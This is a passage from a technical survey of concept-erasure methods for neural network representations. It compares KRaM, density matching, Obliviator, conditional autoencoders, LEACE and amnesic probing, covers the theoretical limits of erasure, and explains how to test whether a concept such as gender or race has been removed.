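A kernel matrix for a batch of 16,384 examples has 268 million entries, so both teams approximate the kernel with between 1,500 and about 16,000 random cosine features. HSIC then becomes the squared norm of an ordinary covariance matrix. Simai and colleagues trained with the exact and approximate versions at equal batch sizes, and utility minus leakage differed by at most 1.9 points. In theory, though, a finite number of features is never characteristic for continuous vectors, so zero covariance in these features does not guarantee independence.

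### KRaM: spreading out each class

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, use a measure from data compression instead of HSIC. Let the rows of $Z$ be $n$ altered vectors with $d$ coordinates. The number of bits per vector needed to store them with an error of about $\epsilon$ is roughly

$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\Big).$$

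This grows as the vectors spread out in more directions, so it acts as a measure of volume. Their method, KRaM, also computes $R(Z\mid K)$, in which each entry of $ZZ^{\top}$ is multiplied by the similarity of the two labels. When this similarity is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, $R(Z\mid K)$ adds up the volumes of the separate classes. KRaM trains a neural network to maximize

$$R(Z\mid K)-\lambda\,|R(Z)-b|,$$

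where $b$ is the volume of the original vectors. The first term pushes examples of the same class apart, while the second keeps the total volume constant. Without the second term, the classes could expand into separate regions. If the total volume shrank instead, everything would collapse together and lose its information.

KRaM's objective does not guarantee independence, or even linear guardedness. Reversing the sign of every vector in one class changes neither volume, so the objective gives the same score to two classes that coincide as to two classes that are negatives of each other, even though a linear classifier may separate the second pair perfectly.

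In practice, KRaM removed far more of the concept than linear methods did. On GloVe, it reduced a neural network probe's accuracy on gender from 100% to 52.6%, with chance at about 50%. On the DIAL tweets, race accuracy fell from 87.7% to 54.0%, and sentiment accuracy from 75.5% to 72.4%. KRaM removed more unrelated information from GloVe than from the tweets. With half of the dataset counted as each word's nearest neighbors, the neighbors before and after erasure overlapped by 65%, while random vectors would give 50%.

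KRaM also works on concepts that are not categories, because it can use any kernel to measure the similarity between labels. For example, it removed six scores for how strongly an online comment mentions various religions, and accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

### Density matching: a projection with a stronger objective

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger return to orthogonal projections but ask more of them. A projection cannot be inverted, and it preserves distances within the subspace it keeps. They write it as $P=UU^{\top}$, where $U$ has $r$ columns, and minimize

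$$\gamma\,\|U^{\top}U-I\|_F^2+\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{class } i,\ \text{class } j).$$

The first term keeps the columns of $U$ close to perpendicular unit vectors, and the second makes the class distributions match after projection. The method then rounds the result to an exact projection. Because training may leave small differences between the class means, a second version first removes these differences with an orthogonal form of LEACE.

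The table shows their results on *Bias in Bios* with frozen BERT vectors, using neural network probes. FaRM is an earlier method based on rate-distortion.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
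| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Deleting one dimension hides gender from linear probes, but here the projection had to delete 618 of 768 dimensions to come close to hiding it from nonlinear probes. It still preserved the profession better than either rate-distortion method. On DIAL, it did worse than KRaM at both hiding race (57.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7%) and preserving sentiment (70.2%, compared with 73.9%).

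Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute such failures to using only linear maps. In the variance example, a projection can only keep $x$, which reveals the class, or delete $x$.

### Obliviator: two alternating steps

Akbari and colleagues use a nonlinear eraser and train it in rounds. Let $x$ be the original vector, $x'$ the input to the current round, and $t$ the task label. In the first step of their method, Obliviator, a small neural network turns $x'$ into $z$ and learns to minimize

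$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,y)-\tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x)-\tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x')-\tau_3\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,t).$$

The first term removes the concept, and the others reward the network for preserving dependence on information worth keeping. Without task labels, the last term drops out. The terms in $x$ and $x'$ are useful even with task labels, because HSIC combines many dependencies into one number and training may sacrifice the weaker ones. A dependency that is weak with respect to $t$ may be stronger with respect to $x$.

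The second step uses an eigenvalue calculation to find smooth functions of $z$ that covary strongly with $x$, $x'$ and $t$ but have no covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, which makes the useful information easier for the next network to pick up. By itself, the second step would only give the kind of protection that kSAL gives, but the HSIC term in the next round can detect the nonlinear traces of the concept that the second step leaves.

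The rounds appear to be necessary. Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, with either one or four hidden layers. Accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then leveled off and oscillated, and gender could still be predicted better than chance.

With both steps, Obliviator reduced the probes to chance accuracy on *Bias in Bios* and both DIAL tasks, where the best earlier methods had left them 8 to 14 points above chance. The last few points took most of the time. On frozen BERT vectors, without task labels, erasing gender took 483 seconds, 324 of them to get from 60% accuracy to chance. With fine-tuned BERT, gender accuracy fell to 65% in about 100 seconds, but getting from 63% to chance took 4,226 seconds. The optimization is not convex, and Akbari and colleagues describe guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

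### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues argue that HSIC is a good measure of what an eraser must remove but not of what it should keep. An HSIC of zero corresponds to independence at any scale, but a high HSIC does not mean that a lot of information remains. In the variance example, dividing $x$ by 10 changed HSIC 54-fold without changing the information. Normalization reduces this problem in Obliviator, but its reward still favors information that suits the chosen kernel.

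They therefore measure preservation by reconstruction. An encoder $e$ turns $x$ into a code $z$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ tries to recover $x$ from the code and the concept label. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x-d(e(x),\,y)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),\,y).$$

Because the decoder receives the label, the code does not need to contain it. The encoder uses only $x$, so erasing a new vector does not require its label. Decoding every code with the same label returns vectors to the original space without adding information about the concept.

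The theorem behind this design uses entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits, and mutual information, $I(x;z)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $z$ reduces the uncertainty about $x$. If $z$ is computed from $x$ alone and is independent of $y$, then

$$I(x;z)=I(x;z\mid y)=H(x\mid y)-H(x\mid z,y).$$

The data determine $H(x\mid y)$, the uncertainty about the vector once the label is known. The last term is the uncertainty about $x$ that remains given the decoder's inputs, and it is zero when reconstruction is perfect. A code that is independent of the concept and allows perfect reconstruction therefore retains as much information about $x$ as any independent code can.

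On *Bias in Bios*, although the autoencoder used no profession labels, it preserved more information about profession than Obliviator did at about the same gender accuracy.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator without and with task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
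| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76.3% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

Simai and colleagues report the best of five runs for every method, so a typical run may do worse. Their figures for DeepSeek are hard to reconcile with the results of Akbari and colleagues, who found that profession accuracy fell only slightly when Obliviator had the task labels. The two teams used different probes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

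### When the theorem's conditions fail

The theorem describes codes that meet both of its conditions, but training is not guaranteed to meet either. On the DIAL tasks, HSIC fell at least 67-fold but not to zero, and a statistical test on samples of 5,000 new tweets still detected dependence in 10 of 20 samples for sentiment and 13 of 20 for mention. Reconstruction can also be far from perfect. In an experiment on toxic text, Simai and colleagues passed the final internal vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B through the autoencoder before generating each word. Perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. The text became similarly unusable when they decoded with the original label, so reconstruction error caused the damage, not the change of concept.

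A second theorem covers imperfect reconstruction. If small changes in $x$ correspond to small changes in the content worth keeping, a low reconstruction error implies that the code preserves most of that content. It does not imply that the concept has been erased, since an encoder that returns $x$ unchanged has zero reconstruction error and erases nothing.

The theory assumes that the content worth keeping is independent of the concept. This assumption also fits real biographies poorly if that content is supposed to include the profession. To see what happens when the assumption fails, Simai and colleagues simulated content consisting of three numbers. They derived a four-class concept from the first number plus noise, then reduced the noise step by step until that number determined the concept.

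At every step, a probe on the code stayed near chance, at 25%. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly predictable from the code, while the first number gradually became harder to recover. In this simulation, the method therefore lost only the information that conflicted with erasure.

### A cost that no eraser can avoid

Some of that loss is unavoidable, and the labels alone determine its minimum size. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a task label holds for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it holds for half of all examples. Any prediction made from a vector that is independent of the group must be positive for the same share $q$ of each group.

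In the first group, 80% of the labels are positive, so at least $|q-0.8|$ of the predictions must be wrong. In the second group, at least $|q-0.2|$ must be wrong. The average error is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12\big(|q-0.8|+|q-0.2|\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12(0.6)=0.3,$$

and no such prediction can be right more than 70% of the time on this population. A better network, a larger dataset or a different eraser would not help. Saillenfest and Lemberger credit Zhao and Gordon (2022) with demonstrating this kind of trade-off.

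The same argument works for more than two task labels and for groups of unequal size. Let $p$ be the share of the smaller group, and let $\delta$ be the share of one group that would have to change labels before both groups had the same mix of labels. The highest possible accuracy is then

$$1-p\,\delta .$$

In the example, $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.6$.

Akbari and colleagues ran an experiment with the same proportions. They selected DIAL tweets so that a chosen share of the happy tweets was in African-American English and the same share of the sad tweets was in Standard American English. They then erased race from vectors produced by DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. For the second column below, we assume that happy and sad tweets were equally common.

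| Share in the selected tweets | Highest possible accuracy on such tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy at 55% on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 80% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 70% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The performance lost to erasure rose from about 1 point to 15. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. That explanation fits if the skew is an accident of data collection. If the population itself had this skew, erasure would reduce performance even if HSIC were measured perfectly.

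Accuracy before erasure did not rise as the skew grew, so the test tweets were probably not skewed. If they had been, race would have made sentiment easier to predict. If the test tweets were balanced, the 70% limit does not apply to them, and the eraser discarded information about sentiment that it could have kept.

### How much information can survive in total?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds how much information an eraser can keep when no task is given. It assumes a finite set of possible vectors, each occurring in only one group, as with a fixed vocabulary in which each word has one gender label. Under perfect erasure, the mutual information between $x$ and $z$ cannot exceed $H(x\mid y)$, the same limit as in the autoencoder's theorem. Each bit kept about $x$ beyond this limit leaks at least one bit about the concept.

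If the 15,000 gender-biased GloVe words are all equally likely, their entropy is 13.87 bits. Once the gender is known, 7,500 words remain possible, which is 12.87 bits. Perfect erasure therefore needs to remove only one bit and can preserve the other 12.87.

An eraser can reach this ceiling by pairing each male-biased word with a female-biased one and giving both the same code, which identifies the pair but not the gender. More generally, *Fundamental Limits* gives such a construction whenever the probabilities in one group are a rearrangement of those in the other.

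For other distributions, an eraser can still reach the ceiling if it may use randomness, as the paper's own method for this case does. The paper holds that the ceiling is out of reach, but this is true only of erasers that always give the same output for the same input. Suppose one group contains two words with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, the other contains two with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and the code has three values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the first group, the first word always gets the first value, and the second word gets one of the other two with equal probability. In the second group, the more common word gets the first value two thirds of the time and the second value otherwise, and the rarer word always gets the third. The code has the same distribution in both groups, and together with the group it identifies the word, so it reaches the ceiling. Splitting the probabilities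 finely enough always makes this possible.

The ceiling counts bits without regard to their meaning. Any pairing of the GloVe words reaches it, even a random one that gives "nurse" the same code as an unrelated male-biased word. The 80/20 example shows that such a code can be useless for a task. Suppose the vector reveals only the group and the task label. Let the code be 1 for members of the first group who have the label and members of the second group who do not, and 0 for everyone else. The code is 1 for 80% of each group, so it hides the group completely. Together with the group it reveals the label, so reconstruction is perfect. The code therefore meets every condition of Simai and colleagues' theorem and retains the maximum information. But half of the people with each code have the label, so a predictor that sees only the code can do no better than chance, while an eraser that uses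 randomness can allow the full 70%.

The trained autoencoders preserved most of the information about profession, so they evidently did not learn such a code. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which probably give similar codes to similar biographies of men and women. But nothing in the loss requires this, so the theorem does not explain the good results on professions.

*Fundamental Limits* also tests its erasers. On synthetic data, they hid the concept completely and reached the ceiling when the groups had matching distributions. LEACE and INLP leaked the concept, and FaRM and KRaM lost much of the other information. The erasers had to estimate the distributions from samples to remove gender from GloVe and religion from OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional text embeddings. They leaked less than earlier methods there, but preserved only about as much other information as the earlier nonlinear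 methods.

### Does the cost lie in the data or in the model?

Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from *Bias in Bios* reduced accuracy on professions less with vectors from Llama and DeepSeek than with vectors from BERT. With DeepSeek vectors and task labels, Obliviator reduced gender prediction to chance and lost little accuracy on professions. They take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world.

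The 70% example shows that this cannot be true in general, because the limit depends only on the labels and applies to every model. Whether such a limit matters for *Bias in Bios* depends on how much the distribution of professions differs between women and men. Women make up 46.3% of the dataset, so at least 43% of one group would have to change professions to match the other group's distribution for the limit to fall below the 80% that BERT achieves before erasure. If the actual share, which can be computed from the labels, is smaller, the labels alone do not explain why accuracy falls below 80%.

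The choice of eraser also affects how much accuracy is lost. On the same BERT vectors and at about the same gender accuracy, the autoencoder preserved 13 to 18 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator. The data and the model were identical, so the eraser caused this part of Obliviator's loss. A trade-off curve therefore gives only an upper estimate of the loss due to the data and the model, and a better eraser may lower that estimate.

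## What does the erased subspace reveal about the network?

Researchers also use erasers to study networks. If deleting part of a representation hides a concept, that part may be where the network stores it. If the deletion also changes the network's behavior, the network may rely on the concept. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* argues that an eraser that removes a concept has also located it.

### What one can read from each eraser

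The direction R-LACE finds is easiest to inspect when the coordinates are pixels. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced photographs of celebrities to 50 by 50 grayscale pixels and ran R-LACE directly on the resulting 2,500-number vectors, without any network. For each of six concepts, including glasses, smiles and beards, deleting one dimension brought a linear classifier to within one point of majority-class accuracy. In the edited photographs, deleting the "smile" dimension blurred the area around the mouth, and deleting the "glasses" dimension added something like sunglasses to every face.

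Erasure only has to make people with and without glasses look alike to a linear classifier, and putting glasses on everyone works just as well as taking them off. The projection probably adds glasses because it sets the component along the deleted direction to zero, and a pixel value of zero is black. Suppose the direction were a single pixel over one eye, with a brightness of 0.8 for bare faces and 0.1 for sunglasses. The projection would turn that pixel black for everyone. LEACE subtracts the mean first, so it would give everyone the average brightness, which is close to that of a bare face if few people wear glasses.

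The regression approach gives each input feature a weight, but a small weight on a concept is neither necessary nor sufficient for hiding it. In the running example, $(x_1,x_2)=(y+n,\,y)$, the second coordinate is the concept itself. An eraser that returns $x_1$ gives the concept a weight of zero, but its output still explains half of the variance of $y$. An eraser that returns $x_1-x_2$ gives the concept a weight of $-1$, and its output is $n$, which contains no information about $y$. Sadeghi and colleagues interpret the near-zero weight of gender on the Adult data as how the eraser achieves fairness, but the better evidence is that newly trained probes could not beat guessing.

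The nonlinear methods don't identify a single erased direction in the original space. The kernelized game deletes a direction in feature space, and the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues doesn't delete a direction. With the autoencoder, however, one can decode the same code with two different labels and compare the results. In the running example, a perfect autoencoder could use $n$ as its code, and switching the label from $-1$ to $+1$ would then add $(2,2)$, the difference between the class means, to every vector. With a nonlinear decoder, the change can differ from one example to the next.

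### Is gender a single direction?

INLP and R-LACE seem to give conflicting results about gender. INLP kept finding new directions in GloVe, while R-LACE needed to delete only one. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from this that a one-dimensional subspace is enough, but the algebra gives one dimension for any concept.

Linear guardedness requires sending the columns of $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ to zero, and a binary concept has two, one for each label. Since $y_1+y_2=1$,

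$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,1-y_1)=-\mathrm{Cov}(x,y_1).$$

Both columns lie along the same direction $s$, so the matrix has rank one (or zero, if there is nothing to remove), and deleting $s$ is enough. With $k$ classes, the columns sum to zero, so at most $k-1$ dimensions need to be deleted. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360.

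Erasing one dimension would also suffice for whether a word has an even number of letters, or for the result of a coin toss for each word. The algebra covers only the fitting data, so R-LACE's success on new GloVe words also shows that the training set was large enough to estimate the direction well. This success doesn't show how the vectors store gender, and nonlinear probes could still recover it.

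The number of dimensions erased does not measure how many copies of a concept a network stores. One network with 100 coordinates might store the concept once, as $x_1=y$, and fill the other coordinates with unrelated noise. Another might store 100 noisy copies, $x_i=y+n_i$, so that each coordinate alone allows a guess at $y$. Subtracting the average of all the coordinates from each one removes $y$ from the whole second network but deletes only one dimension. The number of rounds INLP needs does not measure the number of copies either. With squared error, it needs one round for the second network if all the noise terms have the same variance, and more if the variances differ.

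The vector $s$ also does not show which direction the network uses. A later layer can get some information about the concept from any direction $g$ with $g^{\top}s\neq0$, which is almost every direction.

Concepts differ in how much of the variation in the vectors they account for. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove language from embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French. Before erasure, the two languages formed separate clusters along the direction of greatest variance. LEACE merged these clusters. Erasure improved results on the paper's tasks more when the concept lined up with a high-variance direction like this one.

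### Amnesic probing

A network may encode a concept without using it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by removing a grammatical property from BERT's final vectors with INLP and then having BERT predict the word. If BERT relies on the property, its predictions should get worse.

"Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, because any deletion can do damage. The second supplies the property's true value as an extra input and retrains the word-prediction layer, because INLP may delete other information along with the property. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

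In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before erasure was 94%. The last three columns give its accuracy after erasure.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before erasure | Random deletion | Erasure | Erasure, true value supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
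| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

The clearest case is part of speech with 12 classes, where erasure lowered performance by 32 points and random deletion by only 4. Probes could also detect phrase boundaries easily, but erasing that information did not lower performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance as measured by amnesic probing.

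The result for syntactic role is much weaker, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions and deleting 738 of them at random did almost as much damage as INLP. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, INLP's count of removed directions for syntactic role reached 820, more than the vectors have. Erasure and random deletion both left an accuracy of 4.7%.

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech from BERT's representations reduced its accuracy at predicting hidden words, most of all for function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

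### The objection about correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe is a poor stand-in for a concept. They prove that a probe can use features that merely correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. When a probe does this, INLP damages those features too.

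The proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the first coordinate carries the task and the second the concept. Examples with the concept lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, and those without it at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$. The second coordinate separates the two groups with a margin of 1. But in the examples closest to that boundary, the task coordinate has the same sign as the concept coordinate, so a classifier that adds the two coordinates achieves a margin of 1.41. INLP therefore deletes the direction $(1,1)$. This moves a new example at $(1,3)$ to $(-1,1)$, where a task classifier that correctly used only the first coordinate misclassifies it.

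Kumar and colleagues built "clean" classifiers by training only on examples with the same concept value, so the classifiers had no reason to use the concept. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing whenever task and concept were correlated in the data used for erasure. Accuracy on two tweet tasks fell below 60% with correlated data. They argue that someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from such a drop that the classifiers used the concept.

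Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset where they could change the concept in the text itself. After a few rounds of INLP, changing the concept shifted a clean classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Comparison with random directions cannot rule out this error, because features that correlate with the concept may matter far more to the task than random ones. Supplying the concept's true value is a better safeguard, because it cannot replace unrelated information that INLP deleted. Elazar and colleagues warned that their classifiers could rely on any feature that correlates with the concept, and urged caution about causal conclusions.

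Part of the objection applies to every linear eraser. Let the representation be $(t,y)$, where the task $t$ and the concept $y$ are each $\pm1$ with equal chance and have correlation $\rho$. LEACE gives

$$(t,\;y)\;\longrightarrow\;(t-\rho y,\;0).$$

The erasure has to change the task coordinate $t$, because a linear predictor could otherwise use it to guess $y$. Deleting only the second coordinate would leave a clean task classifier unchanged, but it would not achieve linear guardedness. Hiding a concept requires removing information correlated with it, but a test of whether the network uses the concept should leave that information in place.

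### Amnesic probing with smaller deletions

Better erasers can at least avoid INLP's unnecessary deletions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, followed by accuracy after the matching random deletion. Accuracy before erasure was 94.1%.

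| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion and so provided no evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their controls in every case. However, removing syntactic role reduced performance by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP, so syntactic role appeared much less important than it had with INLP. It is also easy to do more damage than the new controls, because deleting 12 to 45 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT.

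The choice of eraser also changes which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, the effect was greatest at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE.

### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased at an earlier one. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without erasure. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports faster recovery. LEACE removed a measure of spatial extent from the model's internal vectors, but after just one attention sub-layer a linear probe could recover it almost as well as without erasure.

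Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit the first eraser, apply it, pass the altered vectors to the next layer, fit the second eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the original network would not work reliably, because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive.

They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, fitting the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of text and testing them on as many. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random control deletes a subspace of the same rank at each layer. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

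| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

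Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, though it is harder to say how heavily. Given the same vectors, LEACE and full-rank SAL delete the same subspace, so the loss of part of speech cannot explain why SAL did so much more damage. The difference must come from how each method distorts the rest of the vector. Belrose and colleagues therefore point out that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only SAL.

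LEACE distorts the vectors less, but it still left three of the Pythia models with a higher loss than the predictor based on token frequencies. Losing part of speech would not by itself stop a model from using those frequencies, so some of the damage must come from giving frozen layers inputs unlike those in training. The loss could also understate how much the models rely on part of speech, because they may still use nonlinear traces of it that LEACE leaves behind.

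### Replacing a concept instead of removing it

Another reply to Kumar and colleagues is to change the concept's value rather than delete it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two strategies on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The edits targeted whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and were meant to leave the number of "keys" unchanged. To check each edit, they trained separate probes on data in which the two properties were independent, so that knowing one would not help a probe predict the other.

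Completeness measures how close the probe's output for the target property is to the intended result, and selectivity measures how little the output for the other property changes. In every layer, INLP and R-LACE, the two removal methods tested, were far less reliable on the combined score than methods that turn singular into plural or the reverse, though no method was reliable in all layers. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious problems mainly affect removal and don't discredit causal tests in general.

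Their measure requires more than hiding the concept. After a removal, probes trained on unedited vectors should assign equal probability to singular and plural. In the running example, mean projection returns $(n/2,\,-n/2)$, which contains no trace of $y$. Yet a probe trained to predict $y$ from the second coordinate would still base its prediction on $-n/2$. The network's frozen layers could produce the same error, so the stricter standard suits a causal test. LEACE, which returns $(n,0)$, would pass in this example, but Canby and colleagues did not include it.

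*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same two measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all four methods it compares replace the property's value.

It is not always clear what a representation without the concept would mean. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE to explain language models' predictions by comparing them before and after erasure, but only for disease detection, where a symptom can be absent. It considers erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation, which have no "absent" value. LEACE can still be computed for them, since it only makes the class means equal, but the altered vector may not correspond to any real input. Replacing the value is easier to interpret, since it tests, for example, what the model would predict for the same biography with the other gender. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) treats erasure, which tests whether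 a variable is necessary, as complementary to moving a vector along the variable's direction, which tests whether the variable has predictable effects.

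## How can one tell that a concept is gone?

Elazar and Goldberg found that an adversary can fail while the concept remains, so the standard test is to train a new probe on the vectors. If the probe beats guessing on new examples, the vectors still contain the concept. If it fails, a different probe might succeed, so a convincing test has to try several kinds of probe and train each one well.

### Testing with probes

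The probe has to be trained on the altered vectors, because one trained on the original vectors can easily miss a concept that is still there. Simai and colleagues tested activation addition, which steers a language model by adding a fixed vector to its internal states, on states from toxic and non-toxic prompts. A probe trained on the original states classified 99.4% of the altered toxic states as non-toxic. But new probes trained on the altered states could still tell toxic from non-toxic prompts with 100% accuracy, up from 86.8% before the change.

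The probe also needs different training examples from the eraser, and the test examples should be new to both. He and colleagues divided their images by person, fitting the eraser on one group, training the probes on a second and testing them on a third. If photographs of the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, a probe could predict the label by identifying the person.

A common shortcut is to train and test a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser. With LEACE, the result is known in advance because LEACE gives both classes the same mean on these data. The best logistic regression therefore assigns every example the same score, and its AUC is exactly 0.5. This confirms that the software works but provides no evidence about new data. When He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA photographs of new people, linear probes still scored only slightly above 0.5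 on average, but neural networks reached AUCs between 0.863 and 0.903.

Accuracy means little unless one knows the share of the majority class. In the version of the DIAL sentiment data that Simai and colleagues used, 63.1% of the tweets have the same race label, so an accuracy of 64.1% is only one point better than always guessing that label. In the balanced mention data, the same accuracy would be about 14 points better than guessing.

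It also helps to try different kinds of probe. Simai and colleagues trained three kinds on the output of their autoencoder, in addition to the five-layer network behind their main results:

| Probe | Gender, *Bias in Bios* | Race, DIAL mention | Race, DIAL sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
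| Nearest neighbors | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Always guessing the majority class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

No probe was the strongest on every dataset. On the mention data, the neural network's accuracy was less than 3 points above guessing, while the nearest-neighbor probe's was 7 points above guessing. One should therefore report the highest accuracy any probe reaches, as Akbari and colleagues do.

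A probe's settings also affect its accuracy, as the polynomial probes in the kernel experiments on GloVe showed. Simai and colleagues tried seven settings for the support vector machine, trained each neural network from three random starts, and kept the most accurate result.

Reporting the best of many probes can also overstate leakage, because the best of several useless probes will score above chance by luck. He and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the probe on separate validation data. To measure how well an attack can do by luck, they also shuffled the concept labels in the probes' training data among examples with the same task label, then repeated the attack several times. On their chest X-rays, the 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUCs was 0.578, so they counted only higher scores as leakage.

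If an attacker might know the eraser and can invert it, one should also train probes on representations recovered by inverting it. Simai and colleagues ran this test on MiMiC, a steering method that matches the means and covariances of two groups. Probes predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the altered states and 84.9% accuracy from the recovered ones. Inverting the map adds no information, so the altered states still contained information about toxicity that the first probes missed.

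### Testing for independence without a probe

A permutation test checks whether the HSIC between the altered vectors and the labels is larger than chance would explain. In a finite sample, HSIC is above zero even if the two are independent. The test shuffles the labels many times, which breaks any link to the vectors, and recomputes HSIC each time to show how large it gets by chance. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence at the 5% level.

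Simai and colleagues ran this test with 500 shuffles on 20 separate samples of new tweets for each sample size. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence:

| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, mention | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Autoencoder, sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

With independent data, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one rejection on average, and the chance of four or more would be below 2%. The results for 2,000 tweets are already suspicious, then, and those for 5,000 leave no real doubt that some dependence remains.

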